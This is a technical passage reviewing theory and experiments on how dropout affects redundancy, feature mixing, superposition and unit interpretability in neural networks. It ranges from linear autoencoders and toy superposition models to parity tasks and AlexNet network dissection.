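In a network whose layers each have 100 units of 8 bits, a code without redundancy uses all 800 bits in a layer for different information. With a dropout rate of $p=0.5$, the first dropout layer leaves 400 bits on average, and the network cannot restore the rest. The second leaves 200 and the third 100. After $N$ dropout layers, an average of $C(1-p)^N$ bits remain, where $C$ is the capacity of one layer.

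An error-correcting code stores only 400 bits in the 800 bits of capacity, spread so that the units that survive dropout determine all 400. The network can then rebuild the full set of activations before the next dropout layer. If it does this every time, about 400 bits remain after any number of layers, which is Marshall and Kirchner's $C(1-p)$.

Their proof covers a single dropout layer, and extending it to several layers depends on the rebuilding. Communication engineers have studied the same problem in chains of unreliable links. Pakzad, Fragouli and Shokrollahi explain in *Coding Schemes for Line Networks* that a chain can match the capacity of a single link if each station decodes and re-encodes the data. The rate is generally lower if the stations only forward what they receive.

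Reaching this capacity also requires long blocks of data, and 100 units is a short block. The number of survivors averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so even an ideal code that can be decoded from any 50 survivors would fail 46% of the time at each layer. A code that needs only 40 would store 320 bits and fail 1.8% of the time.

The simplest error-correcting code is repetition. Suppose $k$ units hold copies of the same value, and each layer replaces lost copies with the help of a surviving one. The average amount of information that gets through is then

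$$\frac{C\,(1-p^k)^N}{k},$$

which corresponds to the rate that *On Achievable Rates of Line Networks with Generalized Batched Network Coding* (2021) derives for repetition in communication chains. The table gives the result in bits for the 100-unit layers.

| Code | 1 dropout layer | 3 dropout layers | 10 dropout layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redundancy | 400 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Three copies | 233 | 179 | 70 |
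| Five copies | 155 | 145 | 116 |
| Ideal error correction | 400 | 400 | 400 |

With a fixed number of copies, the information still decays exponentially with depth, but more slowly. For a single dropout layer, copying lowers the average amount of information that gets through, although it makes any particular value less likely to be lost.

Marshall and Kirchner also tested whether a network can learn error correction. They trained a very deep network to preserve information under so much dropout that none would remain without error correction. A second network estimated the mutual information between the input and each layer. After training, the information did not decay exponentially with depth. This shows that gradient descent can find some error-correcting code, but it doesn't identify the code. For example, keeping ten copies of each value would lose only 0.1% of the information per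 layer at $p=0.5$, which would be hard to distinguish from no loss.

### One feature on one unit or four

The same trade-off applies to a single feature. At $p=0.2$, dropout removes a feature stored on one unit 20% of the time and otherwise leaves it intact. If four units share the feature equally, dropout leaves all four intact only 41% of the time ($0.8^4$), but it removes all four only 0.16% of the time ($0.2^4$). In the remaining 59% of cases, part of the signal survives.

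The effect on the readout depends on how evenly the feature is spread. Let the feature have strength $x$ and a direction $w$ of length 1. Dropout multiplies each surviving activation by $1/(1-p)$, so the inner product $w\cdot\tilde h$ equals $x$ on average. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(w\cdot\tilde h)=\frac{p}{1-p}\,x^2\sum_i w_i^4 .$$

For a feature of strength 1, the variance of the readout is 0.25 with one unit and 0.0625 with four. With one unit, the readout is either 0 or 1.25. With four, it can be 0, 0.31, 0.63, 0.94 or 1.25, and the last two values account for 82% of cases. Spreading the feature across more units makes small errors more common and large ones much rarer. Squared error penalizes large errors most, so training with it favors spreading.

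*Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) describes how this might happen in a network that reads handwritten digits. If one unit specialized in vertical lines, which are typical of the digit 1, other units would have to learn to detect them for when dropout switches that unit off. The network would then have several vertical-line detectors, each monosemantic.

### Repeated features and mixed features

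Marshall and Kirchner compare a monosemantic code with one unit per feature, a polysemantic code without superposition, and a superposition code. They argue that only the second can recover from dropout. They leave out codes that copy each feature to several units, which are redundant but still monosemantic. *Polysemantic Dropout* relies on their argument but applies dropout only to language models that are already trained, so it doesn't test whether training with dropout makes units polysemantic.

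Suppose a layer uses four units to represent two features, $a$ and $b$, with $p=0.2$. A repetition code gives the units the activations $a$, $a$, $b$ and $b$. A mixed code could use $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$, allowing negative activations for simplicity.

| | Repetition | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic units | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Chance that the surviving units determine both features | 92% | 97% |
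| Total readout variance when only $a$ is present, at strength 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The repetition code needs at least one surviving copy of each feature, while the mixed code needs only two surviving units, whichever they are. For example, adding $a+b$ and $a-b$ gives $2a$, and subtracting them gives $2b$. The mixed code is therefore more reliable, but only if the next layer can detect which units dropout has erased and combine the others accordingly.

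A fixed linear readout can't adapt in this way. For the repetition code, it averages the two copies. For the mixed code, it can estimate the features as

$$\hat a=\tfrac12 h_1+\tfrac14(h_3+h_4),\qquad \hat b=\tfrac12 h_2+\tfrac14(h_3-h_4).$$

When only $a$ is present, mixing lowers the variance of $\hat a$ from 0.125 to 0.094 but raises that of $\hat b$ from zero to 0.031, so the total stays at 0.125. When both features are present at strength 1, the total is 0.25 with or without mixing. Dropout noise therefore favors neither code with this kind of readout.

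Other pressures must therefore determine which is used, and one is limited width. With $k$ copies of each feature, a layer of $m$ units has room for only $m/k$ features before some units have to respond to more than one. In the 100-unit example, repetition gets at most 179 bits through three dropout layers, however many copies it uses. A network that needs to keep 300 bits therefore has to mix features.

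A network can also respond to dropout by representing fewer features. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half, most sharply in narrow networks. They suggest that redundant features take up capacity, so the network discards less essential ones.

Many networks may not need their full capacity. Identifying one of ten equally likely classes takes only 3.3 bits, so a classifier has room for many copies of that information near its output. An autoencoder has to reconstruct its whole input, so using capacity efficiently matters more.

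Repetition may also be easier to learn. A second vertical-line detector is useful by itself, but a unit that computes $a-b$ helps recover $a$ only when combined with another unit. Dropout makes such combinations unreliable, which could favour repetition in a wide enough layer. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### Mixed codes in neuroscience

In neuroscience, *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) compares pure and mixed codes under noise in more detail, although the noise is different from dropout. The stimuli have $K$ features that each take one of $n$ values. In a code of order $O$, each neuron responds to one combination of $O$ feature values. If the features are shape and colour, an order-1 code has neurons for "square" and "red", while an order-2 code has neurons for "red square" and "blue square".

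Noise causes confusion when two stimuli produce similar activity. The relevant quantity is the squared distance between the two most similar stimuli, $\Delta^2$, divided by the squared activity that the code uses, $P$:

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{P}=\frac{2O}{K}.$$

The ratio grows with the order of the code, so mixed codes produce fewer errors at the same level of activity. In simulations with Gaussian noise, the difference was often several orders of magnitude. But mixed codes need more neurons. For three features with five values each, a pure code needs 15 neurons and an order-3 code needs 125. Pure codes can also do better when activity is limited and the size of errors matters more than their number.

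The benefit comes from responding to combinations, which is nonlinear. Johnston and colleagues show that rotating a code does not change its reliability if every neuron has independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, so linear mixtures such as $a+b$ gain nothing under their assumptions.

Dropout also weakens the advantage of combinations. In an example with two shapes, two colours, four units and $p=0.2$, the decoder guesses at random when information is missing. It identifies the whole stimulus 81% of the time from the pure code, which activates two units per stimulus, and 85% of the time from the order-2 code, which activates one. It identifies shape alone or colour alone 90% of the time from either code.

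A "red square" unit is not clearly polysemantic either. It responds to neither red triangles nor blue squares, so it arguably detects a single, more specific feature. The neuroscience results therefore do little to predict whether dropout produces units that respond to unrelated features.

### Eigenspectra of an autoencoder

In their main experiments, Marshall and Kirchner look for redundancy in the covariance matrix of a layer's activations. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the variances along the layer's principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by decreasing variance. The eigenvalues are equal if the layer uses all its dimensions equally, while in a highly redundant layer a few are large and the rest are close to zero.

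They trained a variational autoencoder on images, with a ResNet-18 as its encoder. For each layer, they fitted a power law to the eigenvalues:

$$\lambda_k\propto k^{\alpha}.$$

The variance decays faster when $\alpha$ is more negative. Over the fitted range, from the 10th to the 50th component, it falls by a factor of 5 if $\alpha=-1$ and 25 if $\alpha=-2$.

In the basic model, $\alpha$ was just below −1 in the early layers, above −1 in the middle layers, and −1 or lower in the final layers. The paper describes this model inconsistently. The main text lists ImageNet as the dataset and mentions no dropout, while the methods section lists CIFAR-10 and a dropout rate of 0.2, with ImageNet used only to pretrain the encoder.

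Marshall and Kirchner then varied the dropout rate from zero to 0.8. Higher rates generally made the eigenvalues decay faster. At high rates, the spectra of later layers also looked more like a step, with some large eigenvalues followed by a steep drop. They interpret this as a sign of error correction. The drop was less sharp than a linear error-correcting code would produce, so they suspect the code is partly nonlinear.

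The spectra are consistent with more redundancy, but they don't show whether it comes from repetition or mixing. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent and have variance 1. The repetition code $(a,a,b,b)$ has covariance eigenvalues of 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the mixed code $(a,b,a+b,a-b)$ has 3, 3, 0 and 0, so their spectra differ only in scale. More generally, rotating a layer's activations can greatly change how single units respond without changing the eigenvalues.

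A faster decay can occur without redundancy. A layer with $a$ on one unit, $b$ on another and two unused units has eigenvalues of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which is the same step without any copies. If dropout makes a network discard features, that alone could make its spectrum steeper. The count from Bereska and colleagues makes this a real possibility, although their networks were much smaller and solved a different task.

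### Random projections

Marshall and Kirchner also showed the autoencoder a sequence of images of a moving dot and projected each layer's activations onto three random directions. This turns the sequence into a curve in three-dimensional space. They measured its smoothness with a quantity called the action,

$$E[z]=\frac12\int\|\dot z(t)\|^2\,dt,$$

where $z(t)$ is the position on the curve at time $t$. The action is low if the curve moves slowly and high if it jumps around. According to their theory, the average action is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues, which for an infinitely long power law is finite only if $\alpha<-1$. Real layers have finitely many units, so their sums are always finite, and −1 is at most an approximate boundary.

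Networks with more dropout tended to have smoother curves. Their random projections also explained more of the variance in the input images, especially in deep layers. This is better evidence for redundancy than the spectra alone. A network could also produce a steep spectrum by discarding information, but then a few random projections would not necessarily explain more of the input variance.

These projections used random directions with no preference for the unit axes, so rotating a layer that had its features on single units would give the same results on average. None of the dropout experiments labels what a single unit responds to or counts how many units are monosemantic. Marshall and Kirchner compare explanations of single neurons with explanations of random projections in the language model GPT-2 XL, but they do not vary its dropout rate.

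### Redundancy in logic-gate networks

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured redundancy more directly. They trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units on either COPY, which outputs the first of two input bits, or XOR, which outputs 1 if the two bits differ. They used dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

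Their method, partial information decomposition, splits the information that two units carry about a target $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S .$$

The redundant part $R$ is available from either unit, and each of the unique parts $U_1$ and $U_2$ is available from only one unit. The synergistic part $S$ is available only from both units together. If two units are copies of a random bit and $Y$ is that bit, $R$ is 1 bit and the other parts are zero. If the units are independent random bits and $Y$ is their XOR, $S$ is 1 bit and the other parts are zero.

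Proca and colleagues averaged these quantities over all pairs of units in a layer, using the next layer as the target. Dropout significantly increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both tasks. They also removed units from the trained networks, starting with the least or the most synergistic. Networks trained with more dropout could lose more of their least synergistic units without performing worse. COPY networks kept working until more than half of their units had been removed. XOR networks remained sensitive to losing highly synergistic units, even after training with dropout.

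This supports the first half of Marshall and Kirchner's argument, but not the step to polysemanticity. A COPY network needs only one feature, the first input bit, so its units can all be redundant without mixing features. Dropout also reduced the redundant and synergistic information from the inputs in COPY networks, and Proca and colleagues attribute this reduction to the loss of the irrelevant second bit. If hidden units responded to both bits without dropout, dropout may have made them less mixed.

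### Redundancy in wide networks

Dropout may add little redundancy to large networks because their wide layers already have a lot. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) examined the last hidden layer, with 2,048 units, of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When a linear classifier was trained for a new task, CIFAR-10, using a random 20% of the units, its accuracy was within 5% of the result for the full layer.

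They expected dropout to increase this redundancy, so they trained more ResNet-50 networks with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 in that layer. The rate made almost no difference, but the layer's width mattered much more. In networks with only eight units in the last hidden layer, the classifier needed over 90% of those units to come close to full accuracy.

This is compatible with the results from smaller networks, because dropout acted on only one layer, so information did not have to pass through several dropout layers in a row, and that layer was wide enough to be redundant without dropout. But it suggests that conclusions from networks with ten units per layer may not apply to wide ones.

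Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, also found redundancy without dropout, in the last hidden layer of a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay. Random groups of about 100 of the layer's 512 units classified the training images almost perfectly, and a linear map could reconstruct the whole layer from such a group with little error. The errors looked like independent noise, so Doimo and colleagues call the groups "clones". Clones did not appear without weight decay, or in ImageNet networks, which had up to 8,192 units in that layer but did not fit their training data perfectly.

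Groups of units can be interchangeable whether single units are copies of one feature or mixtures of several. If the layer had ten features with about 51 copies each, a random group of 100 units would almost certainly contain every feature. A mixed code could give the same result. Correlations between pairs of units would help to distinguish the two codes. In a repetition code, every unit has a partner with a correlation close to 1, whereas in the mixed code $(a,b,a+b,a-b)$, with independent features of equal variance, no correlation exceeds 0.71. Measuring how these correlations change with the dropout rate would be a simple test of which code dropout favours.

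## Dropout in small models with known features

For a small network trained with squared error, one can calculate exactly what dropout adds to the training objective. In linear networks, this added term favours units that carry equal loads, which can make units polysemantic even when every feature could have its own unit. Experiments on toy models with known features agree with parts of this calculation and contradict others.

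### The dropout penalty

Suppose a network predicts a vector $y$ by multiplying each activation $h_i$ by a vector of outgoing weights $u_i$ and adding up the results. Dropout replaces each $h_i$ by $\tilde h_i$, which has the same average. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde h_i)=\frac{h_i^2}{1-p}-h_i^2=\frac{p}{1-p}\,h_i^2 .$$

The expected squared error is the error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction. Dropout selects units independently, so the variances of their contributions add up:

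$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|y-\sum_i u_i\tilde h_i\Big\|^2=\Big\|y-\sum_i u_ih_i\Big\|^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i\|u_i\|^2h_i^2 .$$

Averaging the last term over all inputs gives the dropout penalty:

$$R=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i \mathbb{E}[h_i^2]\,\|u_i\|^2 .$$

Dropout penalizes a unit heavily if the unit is strongly active and the output depends heavily on it. The penalty's coefficient is 0.25 at $p=0.2$, 1 at $p=0.5$ and 4 at $p=0.8$.

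*Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control* (Arora, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) derives this penalty for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The readout must be linear, but the hidden units can use any nonlinearity, because the derivation doesn't depend on how the network computes $h_i$.

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, checked the formula on a network with 1,000 hidden units and 1,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained the network with dropout, and then with the penalty added to the loss instead. At a small learning rate, both versions had similar test accuracy, above 88%, at every dropout rate the researchers tried. With neither dropout nor the penalty, accuracy was 79%.

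The formula is exact only when a linear readout directly follows the dropout layer. If nonlinear layers follow instead, the noise passes through them and its effect is harder to calculate. Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, found that dropout in deep ReLU networks can produce negative weights even when the correct output is the sum of the inputs.

### Equal loads on all units

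The penalty has a simple form in a linear autoencoder that uses the same weights to encode and decode:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=W^{\top}h .$$

Row $k$ of $W$ contains both the incoming and the outgoing weights of unit $k$. Let $\ell_k$, the unit's load, be the squared length of this row. If the features are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, then $\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]=\ell_k$, and the penalty becomes

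$$R=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k \ell_k^2 .$$

Since $\ell_k$ is a squared norm, this is a sum of fourth powers of the units' weight norms. For a given total load, it is lowest when all units have the same load.

Rotating the layer leaves $W^{\top}W$ unchanged, so the output without dropout stays the same, but the loads can change. Suppose two units represent two features in perpendicular directions, with squared lengths of 1 and 0.5. If each feature has its own unit, the loads are 1 and 0.5, and their squares sum to 1.25. After a 45-degree rotation, each unit carries half of each feature's squared length, so both loads are 0.75 and their squares sum to 1.125.

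At an angle $\theta$ from the unit axes, the sum is $1.125+0.125\cos^2 2\theta$. It is highest when both features lie on the axes and lowest at 45 degrees, so dropout favours units that mix the strong feature with the weak one. The resulting code is rotated but has no superposition. If both features had a squared length of 1, the sum would be 2 at every angle, and dropout would not favour any angle.

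Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, proved the general result that all units have equal loads at every local minimum, however low the dropout rate. A rotation can equalize the loads of any weight matrix. If the loads are unequal, this lowers the penalty without changing the rest of the loss, so the network cannot be optimal. It cannot be at a local minimum either, because rotating two units with unequal loads slightly toward each other already lowers the penalty.

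According to the theorem, dropout in linear networks with separate input and output weights equalizes the product of incoming and outgoing weight norms across hidden units. Mianjy and colleagues tested this on networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units, at dropout rates of about 9%, 33% and 50%. Averaged over 50 runs, the variance of the products across units fell steadily to zero, faster at higher dropout rates.

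*On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the analysis to deep linear networks and finds the same equalization in a subclass of problems. The proofs for one hidden layer assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, which Arora and colleagues call a strong assumption.

Dropout therefore gives a linear layer a privileged basis, because the penalty depends on the directions of the unit axes. But if features differ in strength and there is one unit per feature, the penalty discourages features from aligning with individual units, so a privileged basis can make polysemantic units more likely.

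### Layers with spare units

Extra units allow a layer to equalize its loads without mixing features. With three units for the same two features, the layer can copy the strong feature onto two units and represent the weak one on the third. Each load is then 0.5, and all three units are monosemantic. However, the directions $(0.71,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ and $(0,\,0.5,\,-0.5)$ represent the features equally well and give the same loads, so the linear penalty is the same even though two of the units now respond to both features.

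A decoder that adapts to the missing units might favour mixing. *An ETF view of Dropout regularization* (2018) analyses a linear encoder followed by a decoder that receives the list of dropped units and computes the best reconstruction from the rest. It conjectures that the best encoder is an equiangular tight frame, a set of equally long weight vectors whose pairwise inner products all have the same absolute value.

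For two features and three units, such a frame consists of three weight vectors at 120 degrees to each other, such as

$$(1,\,0),\qquad(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

Any two surviving units in this three-unit frame determine both features. A repetition code with three units cannot do this, because it has only one copy of one of the features. But two of the frame's three units are polysemantic, and rotating the frame can make all three polysemantic.

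The evidence for the conjecture is incomplete. In an experiment with 75 inputs and 150 units, training with dropout reduced both the largest overlap between weight vectors and the reconstruction error. But the weight vectors did not form an equiangular frame, and the final error was much higher than such a frame would give. *An ETF view of Dropout regularization* attributes this gap mainly to the difficulty of the optimization problem.

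Nonlinear hidden units can favour copying instead. Zhang and Xu illustrate this with two ReLU units that must together reproduce the output of a single target unit. Let the vectors $o_1$ and $o_2$ contain their contributions to the output over the training inputs, so that $o_1+o_2$ must equal the target vector $o^*$. The penalty is proportional to

$$\|o_1\|^2+\|o_2\|^2 ,$$

which is lowest when both contributions are $o^*/2$. Sharing the work equally costs half as much as leaving it to one unit, and both units then respond to the inputs in the same proportions as the target.

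Zhang and Xu call the resulting alignment of weight vectors condensation. They trained a network of tanh units to imitate a single tanh unit with ten inputs. The hidden units' weight vectors pointed in only two directions with dropout but stayed spread out without it. On one-dimensional curves, dropout gathered the weight vectors of 1,000 hidden units around several directions. Adding the penalty to the loss had the same effect as dropout, but the noise from training on only two examples at a time did not.

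In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and Xu counted how many distinct directions they needed to match every unit's weight vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Dropout lowered the ratio of directions to units.

Condensation is direct evidence that dropout can produce copies of a unit. When the target is a single unit, the copies all respond to the same feature. In other tasks, units with the same weights might all respond to the same set of unrelated features, so the number of distinct directions doesn't show whether the units are monosemantic.

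### Weak features in narrow layers

Dropout can also remove features from a linear layer. Consider an autoencoder with the same encoding and decoding weights and $m$ units, trained to reproduce each feature $i$ at a target strength $t_i$. Without dropout, the squared length $a_i$ of the feature's direction would equal $t_i$. With dropout and equalized loads, the network minimizes

$$\sum_i (a_i-t_i)^2+\frac{\lambda}{m}\Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)^2,\qquad \lambda=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

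Setting the derivative for each represented feature to zero gives

$$a_i=t_i-\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_j a_j .$$

Every represented feature loses the same amount of squared length, and a feature with a target below that amount disappears. Mianjy and colleagues derive this shrinkage for the optimal network. The table applies it to two features with targets of 1 and 0.5.

| Dropout rate | Squared lengths with 2 units | Squared lengths with 8 units |
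|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 and 0.35 | 0.96 and 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 and 0.13 | 0.85 and 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 and 0 | 0.63 and 0.13 |

With two units, the weak feature disappears once the dropout rate reaches two thirds. With eight units, it remains up to a rate of 89%, because spreading the feature over more units reduces the noise from dropout.

### Feature directions in the toy model

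The toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues also uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, but it has a ReLU at the output and its features are never negative. Its hidden space has no preferred orientation until dropout acts on the hidden vector $h$, and the effect of dropout depends on the dropout rate.

One set of experiments used many models with two hidden units and equally important features, each active 20% of the time. Each model's orientation was the direction of its longest feature vector. Without dropout, the orientations were spread evenly around the circle. Low dropout rates moved them away from the hidden-unit axes, while rates above about 50% moved them onto the axes. High rates also produced this alignment in models with more hidden units. Dropout had a much weaker effect on orientation, or none, when the features were dense (active on most inputs).

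The linear penalty can explain the first effect only if the features use the two dimensions unequally. Suppose two features of length 1 point in opposite directions and a third is perpendicular to them. When the features lie on the axes, the loads are 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 5. After a 45-degree rotation, both loads are 1.5 and their squares add up to 4.5, so dropout favours the rotated arrangement. For two perpendicular pairs of opposite features or a regular pentagon, the two loads are equal at every angle, so the penalty is the same at every angle.

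The alignment at high dropout rates contradicts the linear result. Moving every feature onto an axis never lowers the sum of squared loads compared with other rotations of the same arrangement, and often raises it. The alignment must therefore depend on the output ReLU, the features' positive averages, or both.

The ReLU alone doesn't explain the alignment in the simplest case. Take two pairs of opposite features with length 1, let one feature be active at strength 1, and set the biases to zero and $p$ to 0.5:

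- On the axes, the active feature depends on a single unit. Its readout is either 0 or 2, so its squared error is always 1. The other three features are correctly read as absent.
- At 45 degrees, the active feature depends on both units. Its readout is 0, 1 or 2, with an expected squared error of 0.5. But half the time exactly one unit survives, and a perpendicular feature then appears at strength 1. This adds another 0.5.

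The total is 1 in both orientations. Rotation makes the active feature more reliable but introduces false detections, which cancel the benefit. The calculation leaves out learned biases and inputs with several active features. The cause of the alignment remains unclear.

The 50% threshold is unlikely to apply generally. In separate experiments with two hidden units and five features of decreasing importance, the features already lay on the unit axes at a dropout rate of 40%. This result also contradicts the linear penalty's prediction, since the penalty favours mixing most clearly when features are unequal.

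Both sets of experiments show that dropout can break the toy model's rotation symmetry without necessarily producing a mixed code. It is hard to predict how dropout would orient features in a larger network, because the experiments used small synthetic models and the direction of the effect changes with the dropout rate and the sparsity of the features.

### Superposition in the toy model

Dropout usually reduced superposition in these experiments. At a dropout rate of 40%, the model with two hidden units and five features never arranged all five in a pentagon. It represented at most four, as two pairs of opposite directions. Models with 20 features and five hidden units also had less superposition with dropout when the features were very sparse.

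Slower training does not fully explain the lower number of features. Even with additional training, the dropout models did not reach the same reconstruction error as models without dropout. Models trained without dropout still had much more superposition than the dropout models when their training was stopped early at the same error. A dropout rate of 15% gave intermediate error and superposition.

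The linear penalty helps explain this reduction. If all loads are equal, the sum of their squares is the total load squared, divided by the number of units. For two units and features of length 1, this sum is 2 with two features, 8 with four, and 12.5 with five. The noise penalty therefore grows with the square of the number of features, while each equally important feature adds the same benefit.

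This calculation can't predict which arrangement the toy model will learn, because a linear autoencoder doesn't use superposition even without dropout, and the output ReLU removes some of the noise included in the linear penalty. But it does show why each feature added to a fixed number of units increases the penalty by more than the last.

A feature spread over several units is more likely to lose at least one of them to dropout. This is another proposed explanation for why overlapping features become less common, but it isn't enough, because a rotated code also spreads features over several units without superposition.

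Part of the evidence comes from the number of dimensions per feature, $D^*=m/\|W\|_F^2$, which generally rose with dropout. But $D^*$ also rises when feature directions get shorter, as they do under dropout. For a feature with squared length $\alpha$ on one unit, the expected squared error at strength 1 is

$$1-2\alpha+\frac{\alpha^2}{1-p},$$

which is lowest at $\alpha=1-p$. At a dropout rate of 40%, the best squared length is 0.6. Two pairs of opposite features in two dimensions would then have $D^*=0.83$ instead of 0.5, although their directions overlap exactly as before. The missing fifth feature is better evidence that dropout reduces superposition, because it doesn't depend on the features' lengths.

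The reduction had one exception, when features were dense and differed in importance. Dropout then gave some of the less important features, which the model would otherwise have ignored, short directions that overlapped with others. Dropout had the same effect in models without the output ReLU, so the ReLU cannot be the cause.

The dropout penalty offers an explanation once it accounts for features with positive averages. Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.8 from an important feature and gains a weight of −0.2 from a less important one. The second feature partly cancels the first feature's average contribution, which lowers the unit's average activation. This can reduce dropout noise, which depends on the mean squared activation.

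| Features | $\mathbb{E}[h^2]\,\lVert u\rVert^2$ with one feature | $\mathbb{E}[h^2]\,\lVert u\rVert^2$ with both |
|---|---|---|
| Always active, uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Active 10% of the time, otherwise zero | 0.0137 | 0.0149 |

Adding the second weight lowers the penalty by 27% for dense features. For sparse ones, the average activation is already close to zero, and the extra variance raises the penalty by 9%. This is consistent with weak extra features appearing only in the dense case, but it doesn't fully explain why the exception occurred only when features differed in importance.

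Shorter feature vectors may also contribute. The output biases can reproduce the features' average values and are not subject to dropout, so the network gains less from long feature vectors. Interference between two features depends on the product of their vectors' lengths, so it is weaker when both vectors are short.

### Effective features in parity networks

Bereska and colleagues tested dropout in networks that solve a task instead of reconstructing their input. In this task, multi-task sparse parity, the network receives 12 bits in three groups of four, plus three inputs that indicate which group matters. It must compute whether the sum of the four bits in that group is odd, and the other eight bits are irrelevant. For example, if the four relevant bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the sum is 3 and the correct answer is "odd".

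The networks had one hidden layer of 16, 32, 64 or 128 ReLU units, with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Bereska and colleagues trained each configuration from five random starts and fitted three sparse autoencoders to each. They then calculated the number of effective features from the autoencoders' activations.

As the dropout rate rose, accuracy fell steadily, and so did the number of effective features, which dropped by up to 50% and most sharply in narrow networks.

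Bereska and colleagues had thought the opposite result plausible because earlier work linked dropout to polysemantic units through redundancy. They explain the difference by distinguishing polysemanticity from superposition. In their account, dropout leads to redundant codes, which leave room for fewer features. A wide layer has enough spare capacity to add redundancy while losing fewer features, which would explain why width matters.

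Zhang and Xu's condensation experiments support the first step of this account by showing that dropout can turn many units into copies, but they don't show that copying causes the loss of features in the parity networks. Bereska and colleagues did not measure how many units carried the same feature, or whether more redundancy accompanied fewer effective features in the same network.

The shrinkage of weak features in linear networks produces the same pattern without requiring exact copies. Noise increases the penalty for representing each feature, and a feature disappears when its penalty exceeds its benefit. This happens at lower dropout rates in narrow layers. The parity networks are nonlinear, so the linear calculation doesn't apply to them directly, but it shows that a sharper loss in narrow networks is not specific evidence for copying.

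The drop in accuracy also allows a simpler explanation. A network that no longer solves one of the three parity tasks may stop representing the features needed for it, whether or not the remaining features have copies. Comparing networks with the same accuracy, or training for longer at high dropout rates, would help show whether the network found a more compact solution or partly failed to learn.

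The scale of the activations is another possible cause. The sparse autoencoders used an L1 coefficient of 0.1 at every dropout rate. If dropout makes a network's activations smaller, the reconstruction error shrinks with the square of their scale, but the L1 penalty shrinks only in proportion to it. The penalty then becomes relatively stronger and can remove weak features from the count even if the network still represents them. Rescaling all layers to the same average squared activation before fitting the autoencoders would test this.

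A lower effective feature count also does not necessarily mean less superposition. If a layer of 64 units goes from 40 effective features to 20, it has fewer effective features than units both before and after, so all the feature directions could have been perpendicular from the start. Bereska and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary.

The parity task would allow a more direct test because the relevant inputs are known. One could measure how each hidden unit responds to the 12 bits and the task indicators, group units with nearly identical responses, and count the groups that respond to bits from more than one task. If copying is responsible, the groups should become larger and fewer as the dropout rate rises, with the largest losses in narrow layers. If features disappear without copying, the groups should become fewer but stay the same size. The same measurements would show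 whether the surviving units become more or less polysemantic, which the number of effective features does not measure.

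## Dropout in trained image and language networks

Experiments on trained image networks have produced conflicting results about whether dropout makes units easier or harder to interpret. Much of the conflict may arise because the experiments applied dropout to different layers at different rates and measured interpretability differently. There is less evidence on language models, and developers of large ones now often pretrain them without dropout.

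### Dropout after conv5 and on conv5

The AlexNet in the batch normalization experiments has dropout only in its first two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7. Zhou and colleagues also trained a variant without dropout. Under network dissection, this variant had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the original, and its accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 50.0% for the original. As with batch normalization, the comparison relies on a single network trained without dropout.

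This result is about which concepts the units match, not how many concepts each unit responds to. A texture detector can be just as monosemantic as an object detector. However, texture labels are less reliable, since human raters accepted 75% of network dissection's object labels for conv5 but only 39% of its texture labels.

Dropout in fc6 and fc7 can affect what conv5 learns, even though it never removes a conv5 unit, because the gradients that train conv5 pass through those layers. One possible mechanism is overfitting. If the fully connected layers memorize the training images, the loss becomes small and conv5 receives little pressure to detect objects. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern, with many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors, in AlexNets that learned without human labels, for example by colouring black-and-white photographs.

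This explanation is less likely because conv5 units in the baseline did not become texture detectors before they became object detectors, so a network that simply stopped learning early would not be expected to have extra texture detectors.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues applied channel dropout, which removes a whole channel at every image position, to conv5 in an AlexNet that classifies 365 types of scene. They used a dropout rate of 0.5 and kept the dropout in fc6 and fc7. Far fewer conv5 units matched a concept in network dissection, and accuracy was 2% lower. Removing any single conv5 unit also reduced accuracy much less on the class it affected most.

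The smaller drops could come from copied or rotated features. The phrase "number of interpretable units" suggests that the count of detectors includes duplicates. If it does, copying alone would not have lowered the count, so some units must have started to mix concepts or to respond to something that has no label in Broden.

Conv5 probably had little room for copies of features. It has 256 units, and tripling that number in the earlier width experiments produced many more unique detectors. Four copies of each feature would reduce the chance of losing it in a training step to 6%, but would leave room for only 64 features on separate units.

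The maximum class-accuracy drops became larger in conv4, which had no dropout. Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe this as compensation. The network may have kept specialized features in conv4, where dropout could not remove them, and spread them over many units in conv5. Alternatively, the network may have been less certain of its answers, so that removing any part of conv4 could change more of them. Removing random directions from conv4 would show whether the increase is specific to its units.

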